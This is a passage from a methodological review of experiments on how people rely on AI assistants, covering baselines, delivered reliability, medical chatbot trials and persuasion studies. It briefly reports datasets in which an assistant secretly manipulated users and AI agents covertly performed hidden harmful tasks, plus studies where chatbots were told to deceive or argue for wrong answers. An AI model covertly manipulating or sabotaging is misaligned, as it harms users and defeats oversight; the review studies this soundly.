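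Møller and colleagues report accuracy separately for people who watched the part of the video that contained the answer and people who did not. The table covers the longer videos. Four of its six values are calculated from the reported differences.

| | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86.2% | 49.6% |
| Helpful chatbot | 93.3% | 85.0% |
| Deceptive chatbot | 81.1% | 17.1% |

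With short videos, the helpful chatbot raised accuracy by about 3 points for people who watched them and 27 points for people who did not. The deceptive chatbot lowered accuracy by about 9 and 29 points, respectively. People's confidence hardly changed between conditions, averaging about 4.5 out of 5.

The table's apparent evidence that watching the video protects people from a deceptive chatbot is weak, because participants chose whether to watch, and having a chatbot affected that choice. With the longer videos, people without AI watched the relevant part for about 72% of the questions, and people with the helpful chatbot for only about 38%. Someone who skips the video without a chatbot may be careless or may already know the answer, which makes them a poor comparison for someone who skips it because a chatbot is available.

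Averaging over everyone in a group avoids this problem because Møller and colleagues assigned people to groups at random. If we weight the figures for the longer videos by how often people watched, overall accuracy was roughly 76% without AI, 88% with the helpful chatbot and 41% with the deceptive one.

Unlike the film study, this one includes an assistant that was usually right, so we can estimate a break-even. If accuracy rises in a straight line from 41% at a reliability of 10% to 88% at a reliability of 90%, it reaches the unassisted 76% at a reliability of about 70%. That is about twice the break-even in Shaw and Nave's first study. One likely reason is that people could find the answers in the videos, so they did well without help.

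This estimate is rough, partly because participants used the deceptive chatbot only after two rounds of mostly good answers. Møller and colleagues stress that their results reflect trust built up in those rounds. People might have followed a chatbot less if it had been wrong from the start, which would have made A0 higher and the break-even lower.

### Why natural errors need separate baselines

The video study used the same questions with the helpful and the deceptive chatbot. When researchers keep an assistant's natural errors instead, the questions it gets wrong may be harder or easier for people than the ones it gets right. If the assistant gets a question wrong because it needs obscure knowledge, most people will probably get it wrong too. Other questions are hard for a model and easy for a person, such as what colour something was in a film the person saw last week.

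A single figure for unassisted accuracy then misleads, and researchers need two. H1 is people's unassisted accuracy on the questions the assistant gets right, and H0 is their unassisted accuracy on those it gets wrong. The gain from having the assistant is:

gain = r(A1 − H1) − (1 − r)(H0 − A0)

The first term is the accuracy people gain on questions where the assistant is right, and the second is the accuracy they lose on questions where it is wrong. If H1 and H0 are equal, as random assignment makes them on average, the formula reduces to the simpler comparison with H.

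Here is an invented example with 100 questions, of which the assistant gets 70 right.

| | Assistant right (70 questions) | Assistant wrong (30 questions) | All 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted accuracy | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Assisted accuracy | 85% | 20% | 65.5% |
| Difference | +15 points | −10 points | +7.5 points |

The formula gives 0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 10, or 7.5 points. If the researchers knew only that people score 58% alone, they would compare both assisted scores with that figure and conclude that right advice raises scores by 27 points and wrong advice lowers them by 38, nearly four times the true loss of 10. They would still get an overall gain of 7.5 points, because the two errors cancel out when the assistant is right 70% of the time.

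They no longer cancel when someone uses the results to predict what would happen at a different reliability. With separate baselines, the break-even formula becomes:

break-even reliability = (H0 − A0) / [(A1 − H1) + (H0 − A0)]

In the example, this is 10 / 25, or 40%. With the single baseline, the researchers would estimate it at about 58%. They would then predict that an assistant that was right half the time would lower accuracy by 5.5 points, when it would raise accuracy by 2.5 points.

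The single baseline can also understate the harm from wrong advice. If people working alone got 52% of the first 70 questions right and 72% of the other 30, they would still score 58% overall. But wrong advice would now lower their accuracy on those 30 questions by 52 points, more than a comparison with 58% would show.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, report the figures needed for this calculation. They took questions from nine existing datasets, with tasks ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deceptive behaviour in transcripts. They ran the model GPT-5-mini 20 times on each question and counted the most common response as its answer. One group of people answered without the model's suggestions, and another saw its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. The comparison covers 122 questions on which the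 model had low confidence.

| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) | All 122 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| With suggestions | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Difference | +17.4 points | +5.3 points | +9.9 points |

The questions the model got wrong were also much harder for people. Accuracy with wrong advice was 24.6%, about 5 points above the baseline for those questions, although this difference could easily be chance. Comparing the 24.6% with the overall baseline of 28.4% would instead suggest that wrong advice had lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

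Xu and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of over-reliance. The suggestions helped significantly only when the model's main answer was right, and people still adopted a suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong. The evidence is weak under the stricter definition of over-reliance, which requires that a person's own answer would have been better. People without suggestions got more than 80% of the questions the model missed wrong, so most of those who adopted a suggestion probably had no better answer to give up. Some of the adopted suggestions were presumably right, because people who adopted one in these cases were correct 22% of the time and the model's second suggestion could be correct when its main answer was not.

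The group without suggestions could still get help, since Xu and colleagues let participants search the web and use other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively. The 122 questions are also not a sample of everyday use, and the model was right on 38% of them, compared with 69% of the wider set.

On that wider set, too, the questions the model failed were harder for people. Xu and colleagues find that the model was wrong and the majority of people right on only 8.9% of the questions. This implies that the majority was right on roughly 29% of the questions the model failed and 60% of those it answered correctly. Two datasets were exceptions. One contained conversations in which an assistant secretly tried to manipulate a user, and the failures of people and the model hardly overlapped. People noticed social manipulation, such as attempts to obtain a researcher's email address,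 while the model detected suspicious links. The other contained records of AI agents, some of which had carried out a hidden harmful task alongside their assigned one. People noticed familiar kinds of fraud in these records, while the model detected sabotage buried in routine operations. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the assistant's failures are hard for people.

If the unassisted group answers the same questions as the assisted group, researchers can sort both groups' answers by whether the assistant was right, usually without recruiting more participants. This is simple when everyone sees the same stored answer to a question. When a live chatbot gives people different answers to the same question, researchers need a rule for sorting the questions. Xu and colleagues, for example, used the model's most common answer.

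Even separate baselines don't guarantee a good prediction for a better model. Suppose a new model correctly answers ten questions that the old one got wrong. Those ten join the group that the assistant gets right, and they may be harder for people than the questions already there. H1 and A1 would then change along with r. It is safer to sort the questions again using the new model's answers, and to test people with those answers where possible.

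### Whether engineered errors resemble real ones

Engineered errors are wrong answers that researchers produce on purpose, either by instructing the assistant to err or by choosing questions it fails. They help predict what will happen outside the experiment only if people respond to them as they would to ordinary mistakes. Raees and Papangelis warn that experiments with simulated AI may not reproduce how people behave with a real system. How people respond to an error probably depends on how plausible it is, how the assistant words it, and whether anything warns them.

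Experimenters partly control how plausible the assistant's errors are. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave the wrong answers that people were already likely to find tempting, so its errors often matched their first thoughts. Less tempting errors might have fooled fewer people. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted writing, put one error into the plans for three of its five tasks. The researchers told the model which type of error to make and aimed for mistakes that could arise from misreading the task. They acknowledge that varying the type from task to task may have influenced how participants behaved.

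Møller and colleagues also controlled the chatbot's wording in the video study. They told it to change numbers, dates and names, to refer to real moments in the videos, and never to say "maybe" or "possibly". Some real errors are just as confident, but others are hedged or noncommittal, and an experiment that removes every hedge will probably overstate the harm those errors do.

The deceptive chatbot may also have been easier to catch than a real one, because it was wrong about nearly everything in the last round. Someone who checked one answer against the video had good reason to doubt the rest. For short videos, participants asked the chatbot and then watched the relevant part on 7.9% of questions with the helpful version and 15.7% with the deceptive one. An assistant that errs once in twenty answers gives people much less reason to start checking.

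The assistant's errors in Marcoccia and colleagues' study are more natural in one respect, because a model produced them without being told to be wrong. But participants didn't see some of the warning signs they might have seen in ordinary use. Step 3.5 Flash gave different answers, including a boar, a crocodile and a wolf, when asked about the animal on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. A user who asked twice might have noticed the contradiction, but from Study 1b onwards participants saw only one stored reply per question.

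The other models' replies contained more clues. ChatGPT-5.5 described the figurehead as a sea monster or dragon but showed pictures of a bird-shaped bow beside that description. Claude Sonnet 4.6 said the figurehead changed from one album to another and asked which one the user meant. Participants who saw replies like these might have answered "I don't know" more often than those who saw a single confident sentence.

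To test how realistic their engineered errors are, researchers could mix them with mistakes collected from ordinary use and compare how often people accept each kind when they aren't told which is which. The video study already contains some of the material for this test, since the helpful chatbot was wrong in 3% to 16% of its replies.

Researchers can also combine natural errors with random assignment by running a model many times on the same question. Step 3.5 Flash called the turtle in *Momo* grey, yellow and green on different runs, and only green was right. Researchers could collect questions like this one, that the model only sometimes gets right, and randomly choose which of its real replies each participant sees. They could then compare how people respond to right and wrong answers to the same question, using wrong answers that the model gave without being told to err. This method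 leaves out questions the model gets wrong every time, so it can't measure how people respond to those mistakes.

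## Recording how reliable the assistant was in use

Researchers have to save participants' conversations with a live chatbot and score the chatbot's answers to find out how reliable it was in a study. *Delivered reliability* is how often the answers participants received were correct. It can differ greatly from the same model's score when researchers test it alone.

### What changes when people do the asking

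A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. The tester gives the model each question in full, often with a list of possible answers, and records its answer. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) examined how far ordinary use departs from this by having online workers answer 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, with and without a chatbot. The chatbot ran either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Workers with the chatbot had to send at least one message but could write whatever they liked. Only 34% of the conversations resembled a benchmark test, with the user repeating the question almost exactly, the model answering it and the user submitting that answer.

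Chang and colleagues also ran each model alone 50 times on every question. They then looked at questions that a model had answered correctly all 50 times but that some participants using it still got wrong. In more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o, the model gave the participant the right answer only 36% of the time. It gave a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. A researcher who relied on the benchmark score would have taken the assistant to be right every time and concluded that all these people had ignored correct advice, when most of them never received any. Often they had asked a related but different question, or left out a fact that a maths problem needed. (These percentages cover only conversations that ended in a wrong answer, so they don't estimate delivered reliability for the whole study.)

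An assistant can also be right more often in use than its benchmark score suggests. Some participants who used GPT-4o reached the right answer on questions the model almost never got right alone, and in 49% of those conversations the model had given them that answer.

People often reveal the facts of a problem gradually, which may make a model less accurate. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports simulations in which models performed 39% worse on average when they received a task in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. The models tended to guess the missing details early and then stick to those guesses. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that the simulated users never corrected the model's wrong assumptions. Real users sometimes do, so the drop in performance may be smaller for them.

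Even identical messages can get different replies, because chatbots usually generate text partly at random. Some people also never ask the chatbot. Shaw and Nave's participants opened the chat on only about half of the puzzles, so its accuracy didn't affect them on the rest.

### The Oxford study of medical scenarios

A large study shows how much of a model's medical knowledge can fail to reach its users. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten scenarios. The conditions behind the scenarios ranged from the common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on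 the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had compiled the list of relevant conditions.

Three randomly assigned groups used chatbots running GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group gave 600 responses. Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

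| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

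The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which means it named one in at most about 48% of cases. The four groups chose the right course of action about equally often, in 43% of responses overall.

The table shows two separate losses in how often relevant conditions were named. On average, the models named one about 26 percentage points less often in conversation than alone, and participants named one at least 34 points less often than the chatbots they were talking to. To explain the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out information the model needed, and in nine of those the participant never added any more symptoms. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which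 limited the chatbot's replies. Part of the loss may also arise because the researchers explicitly asked the models for conditions, while a participant might only have asked whether to see a doctor.

The models also made mistakes. When two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In two other conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the participant gave more details.

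The second loss arose partly because participants had to choose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than the chatbots at separating relevant conditions from irrelevant ones. Bean and colleagues counted a response as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones. Under that rule, participants would have scored about 69% if they had copied down every condition the chatbot mentioned, roughly double their actual score.

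The courses of action need a different explanation, because the models were right only 56.3% of the time on average even when they had the full scenario. A participant who passed on every detail and copied the answer would still have been wrong in more than four cases out of ten. Bean and colleagues report how often a relevant condition came up in the conversations, but not how often the chatbots recommended the right course of action. Readers therefore can't calculate how accurate participants were when the advice was right (A1) and when it was wrong (A0) for the decision that matters most to a patient. The researchers published the conversations, so others could score them.

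Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well participants did when using the models. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 simulated conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

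### Physicians with GPT-4

An earlier trial had found a similar gap among doctors. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six diagnostic cases in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Scorers who didn't know each physician's group marked both the reasoning and the diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the estimated difference of 2 points had a 95% interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone, given a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand, had a median score of 92%.

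Goh and colleagues saved the physicians' conversations with GPT-4. Three transcripts were lost, and the other 22 show that each of those physicians used it. The published results do not report how often GPT-4's replies were right. The physicians may have received worse answers than the researchers did, or they may have received good answers and dismissed them. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial tested none of the proposed explanations, which include poor prompting and doctors' attachment to their first impressions.

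Later results are mixed. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage five cases, those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and helped much less when the model's answers were biased. Readers could more easily tell why these results differ if every trial reported delivered reliability.

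### Logging and scoring the answers

To measure how reliable the assistant was in use, researchers need to save every message and reply, with the time, the participant, the question and the exact version of the model. The version matters because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot's name partway through a study. Asking participants whether they used other tools is also worthwhile, because the log won't show it.

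Before scoring, researchers have to decide what counts as the assistant's answer, because a chatbot may suggest three medical conditions or change its answer partway through. Bean and colleagues counted any relevant condition that came up in the conversation, which makes a chatbot look more reliable the more conditions it suggests. Chang and colleagues recorded whether the first and last answers were correct. The best default is probably to score the last answer before the participant decides, and to report the first as well to show whether the conversation helped. If the assistant offers several answers without choosing between them, researchers should report that as a separate category, because the participant still has to choose.

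Scorers need the answer key, but they should not see the participant's final answer. If they know that someone answered correctly after an ambiguous reply from the assistant, they may read the correct answer into that reply. The assistant then seems more reliable than it was, and people seem to follow it more closely than they did. Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the conversations and gave it both the log and the participant's final answer, so their figures are open to this bias. They could have avoided it by withholding the participant's answer.

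Even blind scorers can disagree. For *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters assessed twelve of the Oxford conversations without knowing which model was used or how the participant had done. When a chatbot failed to reply, one rater treated it as a technical fault and the other as hostile behaviour. Studies should set written rules for such cases in advance, have two people independently score at least a sample of the replies, and report how often they agree.

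Studies need to count refusals and technical failures separately. Suppose participants consult a chatbot 200 times. It answers correctly 140 times and wrongly 30 times, declines to answer 20 times, and fails to reply 10 times. It was right in 70% of all consultations and in 82% of those where it gave an answer. If researchers count refusals as correct, as Møller and colleagues did in the video study, the figure is 80%. All three percentages are accurate, but a reader given only one can't calculate the others.

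Refusals also affect people differently from wrong answers, since they leave people without help but don't mislead them. The accuracy formula can include them as a third term:

A = r·A1 + w·A0 + u·Au

Here w is the share of questions the assistant got wrong, u is the share on which it gave no usable answer, and Au is people's accuracy on those questions. The shares r, w and u add up to 100%.

Studies can easily leave an assistant's failures out of the record. Bean and colleagues replaced 98 participants because GPT-4o or Llama 3 had timed out without replying. Replacing them makes sense in a study of medical advice, but the results therefore describe chatbots that always reply.

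Finally, researchers should report r both for all the questions and for those on which people consulted the assistant. The two values can differ widely if people ask for help mainly with hard questions. In a hypothetical study, participants consult the assistant on 50 of 100 questions, and it gets 30 right. The researchers put the other 50 to it themselves, and it gets 45 right. Its reliability is 75% over all the questions but only 60% over those on which people consulted it. If people would have got 65% of those right alone, copying the assistant lowered their accuracy, although a reader who saw only the 75% would probably conclude that it helped. The report should also say that the assistant's answers to the other 50 questions came from a test of the AI alone.

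### Sixteen right out of twenty

An assistant that is right on 16 of 20 questions is 80% reliable on those questions. Researchers usually want to know how often it would be right on other questions of the same kind, and 20 questions give only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from about 58% to 92%.

To narrow this interval, a study needs more questions, not more participants. Whether 50 people or 2,000 see the same 20 stored answers, 16 of those answers are right. With a live chatbot, more participants give a better estimate of how often it answers those 20 questions correctly, but they add no information about other questions. If the assistant is right on 80 questions out of 100, the interval is about 71% to 87%, and at 160 out of 200 it is about 74% to 85%.

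The uncertainty can change a study's conclusion. Suppose people score 65% alone, 85% when the assistant is right and 30% when it is wrong. At a reliability of 80%, the formula gives an assisted accuracy of 74%, a gain of 9 points. At 58% reliability, assisted accuracy would be about 62%, a loss of 3 points. At 92%, it would be about 81%, a gain of 16 points.

The intervals above use Wilson's method, which suits small samples. The more common formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, gives 62% to 98% for 16 right answers out of 20. If the assistant gets all 20 right, that formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that its accuracy is certain to be 100%. Wilson's method gives about 84% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) ran simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and found that the common formula's intervals were usually too narrow for small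 sets of questions. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's method or a simple Bayesian one.

All these methods assume that the questions are independent and resemble a random sample of the kind the researchers care about. Several questions about the same video are not independent, so they provide less information than the same number of questions about different videos. When researchers choose the questions to set the assistant's reliability, as Cohen and colleagues did with their puzzles, an interval has no meaning because the reliability figure only reflects their choice.

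### Letting results vary by question

The effect of having an assistant also varies from question to question. An assistant may help a great deal on one medical scenario and do harm on another, so an average over ten scenarios depends on which ten the researchers wrote. The uncertainty in the average effect has roughly two parts:

variance of the average effect ≈ (variance of the effect between questions) / (number of questions) + (variation between people and their answers)

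Adding participants shrinks the second part but not the first. Suppose the assistant's true effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With ten questions, the 95% interval for the average effect extends at least 14 points on either side of the estimate, however many people take part. With 40 questions, the minimum is about 6 points.

A statistical analysis that ignores differences between questions treats a thousand answers to ten questions as if they were answers to a thousand different questions. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) describes this mistake as pervasive in that field. The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model, which estimates an average effect while allowing people to differ in ability and questions to differ in difficulty. The model should also allow the assistant's effect to differ between questions, because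 this variation limits how far the result generalises.

Goh and colleagues used a mixed-effects model that allowed for differences between physicians and in case difficulty, but they had only six cases. Bean and colleagues compared their groups with chi-square tests, which treat the 600 responses in each group as independent, although the responses came from ten scenarios and many participants gave two. These tests are good evidence that the control group named more relevant conditions on these ten scenarios, but weaker evidence that it would do so on another ten. Bean and colleagues say that results might differ for rare conditions or less typical symptoms.

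### How results age

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published the article in February 2026. On the project's web page, they write in the present tense that "chatbots still make terrible doctors". The experiment supports this for three models from 2024. In the article, they write more cautiously that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but that it is unclear whether people using them would do better too.

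The simplest way to update such a result is to put the same questions to a current model, as Marcoccia and colleagues did with their film questions. This takes a few hours and shows whether the old assistant's errors are still typical. It would show very little about naming conditions in the Oxford scenarios, because the 2024 models already did this about 95% of the time on their own, and most of the failures happened in the conversations. A re-run would be more useful for the courses of action, which the old models got right only 56% of the time.

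A model may also score higher on old questions because it has memorized the answers. Bean and colleagues wrote new scenarios so that the models could not have seen them in training, but the scenarios and answers are now public, and companies may have trained later models on them. Goh and colleagues used unpublished cases, which remain suitable for re-testing, but outsiders cannot use them.

Newer models correct some kinds of mistake more than others. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) describes a test of whether GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would repeat mistakes that models had made in medical conversations. The test reproduced 74.1% of the mistakes about patient safety and triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care), but only 18.0% of those about the final diagnosis. The researchers could make a scenario harder when both models handled it correctly,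 so these percentages overstate how often the newer models would fail in the original situations. The difference between the categories still suggests that a single overall score can hide important errors.

Researchers with logged conversations can also send participants' opening messages to a current model. They would learn whether it asks for missing symptoms or answers too soon, and how often its first reply is right. They can't replay the rest of the conversation, because each later message responded to what the old model had written.

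Neither kind of re-run shows how people would treat the new answers. A newer model may give clearer explanations, so that people accept more of its correct advice, or it may sound more convincing when it is wrong. People may also consult it more often as they get used to chatbots. Only another experiment with participants can show whether A1 and A0 have stayed the same.

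## What participants know about the assistant's reliability

Whether people accept an assistant's answer depends on how often they expect it to be right, which can differ greatly from how often it is right. Participants base this expectation on their own use of chatbots, what researchers tell them, or the errors they notice. Researchers need to know this expectation to judge whether someone who followed a wrong answer made a mistake. They also need it to predict results for a better or worse assistant, because people may treat an assistant's answers differently once they learn how reliable it is.

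### When following advice makes sense

People who only want to be correct should follow advice when they think it is more likely to be right than their own answer. Suppose someone expects to solve 46% of puzzles alone, about the average in Shaw and Nave's first study, and believes a chatbot is right 90% of the time. When the chatbot's answer differs from theirs, they seem to have a 46% chance of being right by keeping their answer and a 90% chance by switching, so they should switch.

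Those percentages need adjusting when the person and the chatbot disagree, because at least one of them must be wrong. If the person's errors are unrelated to the chatbot's, the chatbot is right and the person wrong on 0.90 × 0.54, or 48.6%, of puzzles. The person is right and the chatbot wrong on 0.46 × 0.10, or 4.6%. When they disagree, the chatbot is more than ten times as likely as the person to be right. The adjustment never changes which answer the person should choose, because the chatbot's answer is more likely to be right whenever the person's estimate of the chatbot's reliability is higher than their confidence in their own answer.

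Suppose the chatbot was wrong on this puzzle. The person has copied a wrong answer and may have given up a right one, but the decision was still sound. In the same way, it is sensible to take an umbrella when the forecast gives a 90% chance of rain, even if the day stays dry. The person could also be mistaken about how often the chatbot is right and still have decided reasonably. If it were right only half the time, someone who copied every answer would score 50%, still slightly more than they would alone. If it were right 6% of the time, they would score far less than they would alone, and whether they were at fault would depend on what evidence they had about the chatbot.

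Shaw and Nave accept much of this. They write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be optimal. Their data also suggest that people's trust in AI affects how they use it. Participants who scored higher on a short questionnaire about trust in AI opened the chat more often and, once they had opened it, were more likely to follow its wrong answers. But they filled in the questionnaire after the puzzles, so their scores may partly reflect how they had just used the chatbot.

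The rule is hard to apply because people often misjudge their own accuracy. Shaw and Nave's unaided participants were 65% confident on average, well above their actual accuracy, so if they had believed the chatbot was right 60% of the time, many would have kept their own answers and done worse. People also need to know how reliable the assistant is on the particular question, since an assistant that is excellent at arithmetic may often be wrong about the props in a film.

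### Could participants have known that the film answers were wrong?

Delegation can be sensible when people have good reason to believe a tool is reliable, even if it isn't. In the film study, Marcoccia and colleagues rule out sensible delegation because their assistant was nearly always wrong, but choosing hard questions doesn't remove people's belief that the tool is reliable.

Participants had little information about this assistant. Marcoccia and colleagues never showed them the model's name, and the published methods don't mention telling them how accurate it was or giving them feedback after each answer. Participants could only go by their experience with other chatbots, which would often have been encouraging, since two newer models did well even on these questions.

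The payment rule allows a rough check on whether people acted sensibly given what they believed. With 10 cents to gain or lose and nothing for "I don't know", the expected payment for answering with a probability p of being right is:

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents

This is positive when p is above 50%. In the study that measured confidence, paid participants with the AI were 73.5% confident on average, so they expected to gain about 5 cents per question by answering. Given that belief, they were right to answer. Unpaid participants lost nothing by being wrong, so they had no financial reason to decline.

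Marcoccia and colleagues still have a good case that some participants deferred too readily. Payment raised accuracy among people with the AI even in the two studies where it made no difference to people without it, so some unpaid participants must have been able to do better. They conclude that AI reduces people's willingness to use their own judgement, but not their ability to. They also point out that people usually give advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view when moving halfway would be more accurate.

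A few of the replies also contained mistakes that someone who knew the film could have spotted. One said that Monica in *Like a Cat on a Highway* is played by Monica Bellucci, but the actress is Paola Cortellesi. Another said that Agatha in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* has a pentagram-shaped birthmark on her neck, but her birthmark is on her face and shaped like Mexico. Participants who remembered these details had good reason to distrust the AI on later questions too. Those who had never seen the films had no such warning, and most participants were in the United States, where probably few people have seen the Italian comedy.

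So some of the deference in the film study was probably careless, and some was reasonable deference to an assistant that turned out to be bad. Study 2 could help separate the two because it recorded how confident people were in each answer. Someone who believes the AI is right about 75% of the time should keep a correct answer they are 90% confident in, but give up a correct guess they are only 30% confident in. If people without the AI were right and more than 75% confident on, say, 18% of questions, unpaid participants who followed this rule should have got at least 18% right with the AI. The unpaid participants actually got 10%. The gap would be a minimum estimate of how much accuracy they lost by deferring carelessly.

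Researchers could answer the question more directly by telling a randomly chosen half of the participants that the AI gets most questions of this kind wrong. If these participants said "I don't know" as often as people without the AI, expectations would explain most of the original effect. If they still copied its answers, Marcoccia and colleagues would have much stronger evidence that people defer to an available answer whatever they know about its source. Researchers could also ask everyone beforehand how many of the six questions they expect the AI to get right, which takes a few seconds and would be useful in almost any study of reliance.

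### Telling people and letting them see

People can learn how reliable an assistant is by being told about it or by seeing its results. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach compared the two in 2019, in experiments where laypeople made predictions, saw a machine-learning model's predictions and could then revise their own. Both the accuracy that the researchers stated and the accuracy that participants observed affected how much participants trusted the model. The effect of the stated accuracy also depended on the accuracy they later observed.

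An accuracy figure is only useful to participants if it applies to the questions they will face. If Cohen and colleagues had told students that their model scored 87.9% on the wider set of puzzles, students who took the figure seriously would have trusted the model too much on the selected puzzles, and the researchers would have recorded that trust as over-reliance. Researchers who state an accuracy should calculate it from the study's own questions and report exactly what they told participants.

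In 2000, Yaniv and Kleinberger found evidence that people can judge an adviser without being told the right answers. Participants estimated the dates of historical events and then saw an adviser's estimates. An adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450 is obviously ignorant, and one who gives a range from 1100 to 2020 is obviously unsure. A chatbot that recommends one of two options and argues for it fluently gives people much less evidence of its reliability.

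### Four experiments with good and bad advisers

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn how reliable a chatbot is from talking to it. Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two answers to choose from, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were tricky enough that people got only about half right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

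The adviser established a track record in the first four conversations by arguing for the correct answer in all four, two or none of them, depending on the group. It agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched. In the conditions with feedback, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

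In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for the assigned answer as persuasively as it could. Participants in Experiments 1 and 2 were not told that the adviser was a chatbot, but they were warned that it might not always be correct and told to think critically. The consent form also mentioned that the study involved some deception. These participants therefore had more reason to be suspicious than most chatbot users do.

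The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Earlier advice all right | Half right | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chatbot | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: chatbot | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: chatbot | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: chatbot | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
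| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| 4: chatbot | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The percentages are hard to compare between experiments because the researchers chose the fifth question differently each time. In Experiments 1 and 2, with 123 and 128 students, they chose a question the participant had felt least sure about, and the chatbot's answer was right for about half of the participants. In Experiment 3, with 420 students, they chose the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the chatbot was always wrong. In Experiment 4, the 263 online participants who received advice were on average 90% confident in their original answer, which was wrong about half the time.

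People who received feedback followed an adviser with a good record more than one with a bad record, but the record made no detectable difference to people who received none. In Experiment 2, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of people, compared with 90% for one that had been right four times. Experiment 3 is the best test of feedback because the researchers randomly assigned people to receive it or not.

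The paper's abstract gives 67% and 21% as the rates at which people came to trust helpful and unhelpful models. Both figures come from the fifth conversation in Experiment 3, among 106 people who received feedback. Even the "helpful" chatbot was wrong in that conversation, so the 67% are people who had seen it give four correct answers and then let it talk them out of a correct answer of their own. Readers of the abstract could easily take the two figures as averages over all four experiments, or assume that the 67% benefited from following the helpful chatbot. The 38% and 48% also come from the fifth conversation, among 97 people who received no feedback.

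These people were, on average, about 95% confident in the answer they gave up, but confidence was a poor indicator of accuracy in this experiment. Across the four experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A participant who understood this, and who had seen the chatbot get four tricky questions right, would have been sensible to switch. The researchers selected questions on which switching was a mistake, and participants had no way of knowing that.

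The students who followed a consistently wrong chatbot in Experiment 1 are harder to defend. They had seen it fail four times and rated its reliability at only 2.5 on a seven-point scale, yet 61% still switched to its answer. But they were also unsure of their own answers. Their confidence averaged 21% on Jones and colleagues' scale, where 0% meant entirely unsure, so it was equivalent to about a 60% chance of being right. Suppose a student's earlier experience with chatbots counted as much as seeing ten answers, nine of them right. Adding four wrong answers lowers the estimated reliability to 9 out of 14, or 64%, which is still slightly better than 60%. A student who strongly trusted chatbots after years of use could therefore reasonably follow this one after four errors, although the low ratings suggest that many students no longer had that trust.

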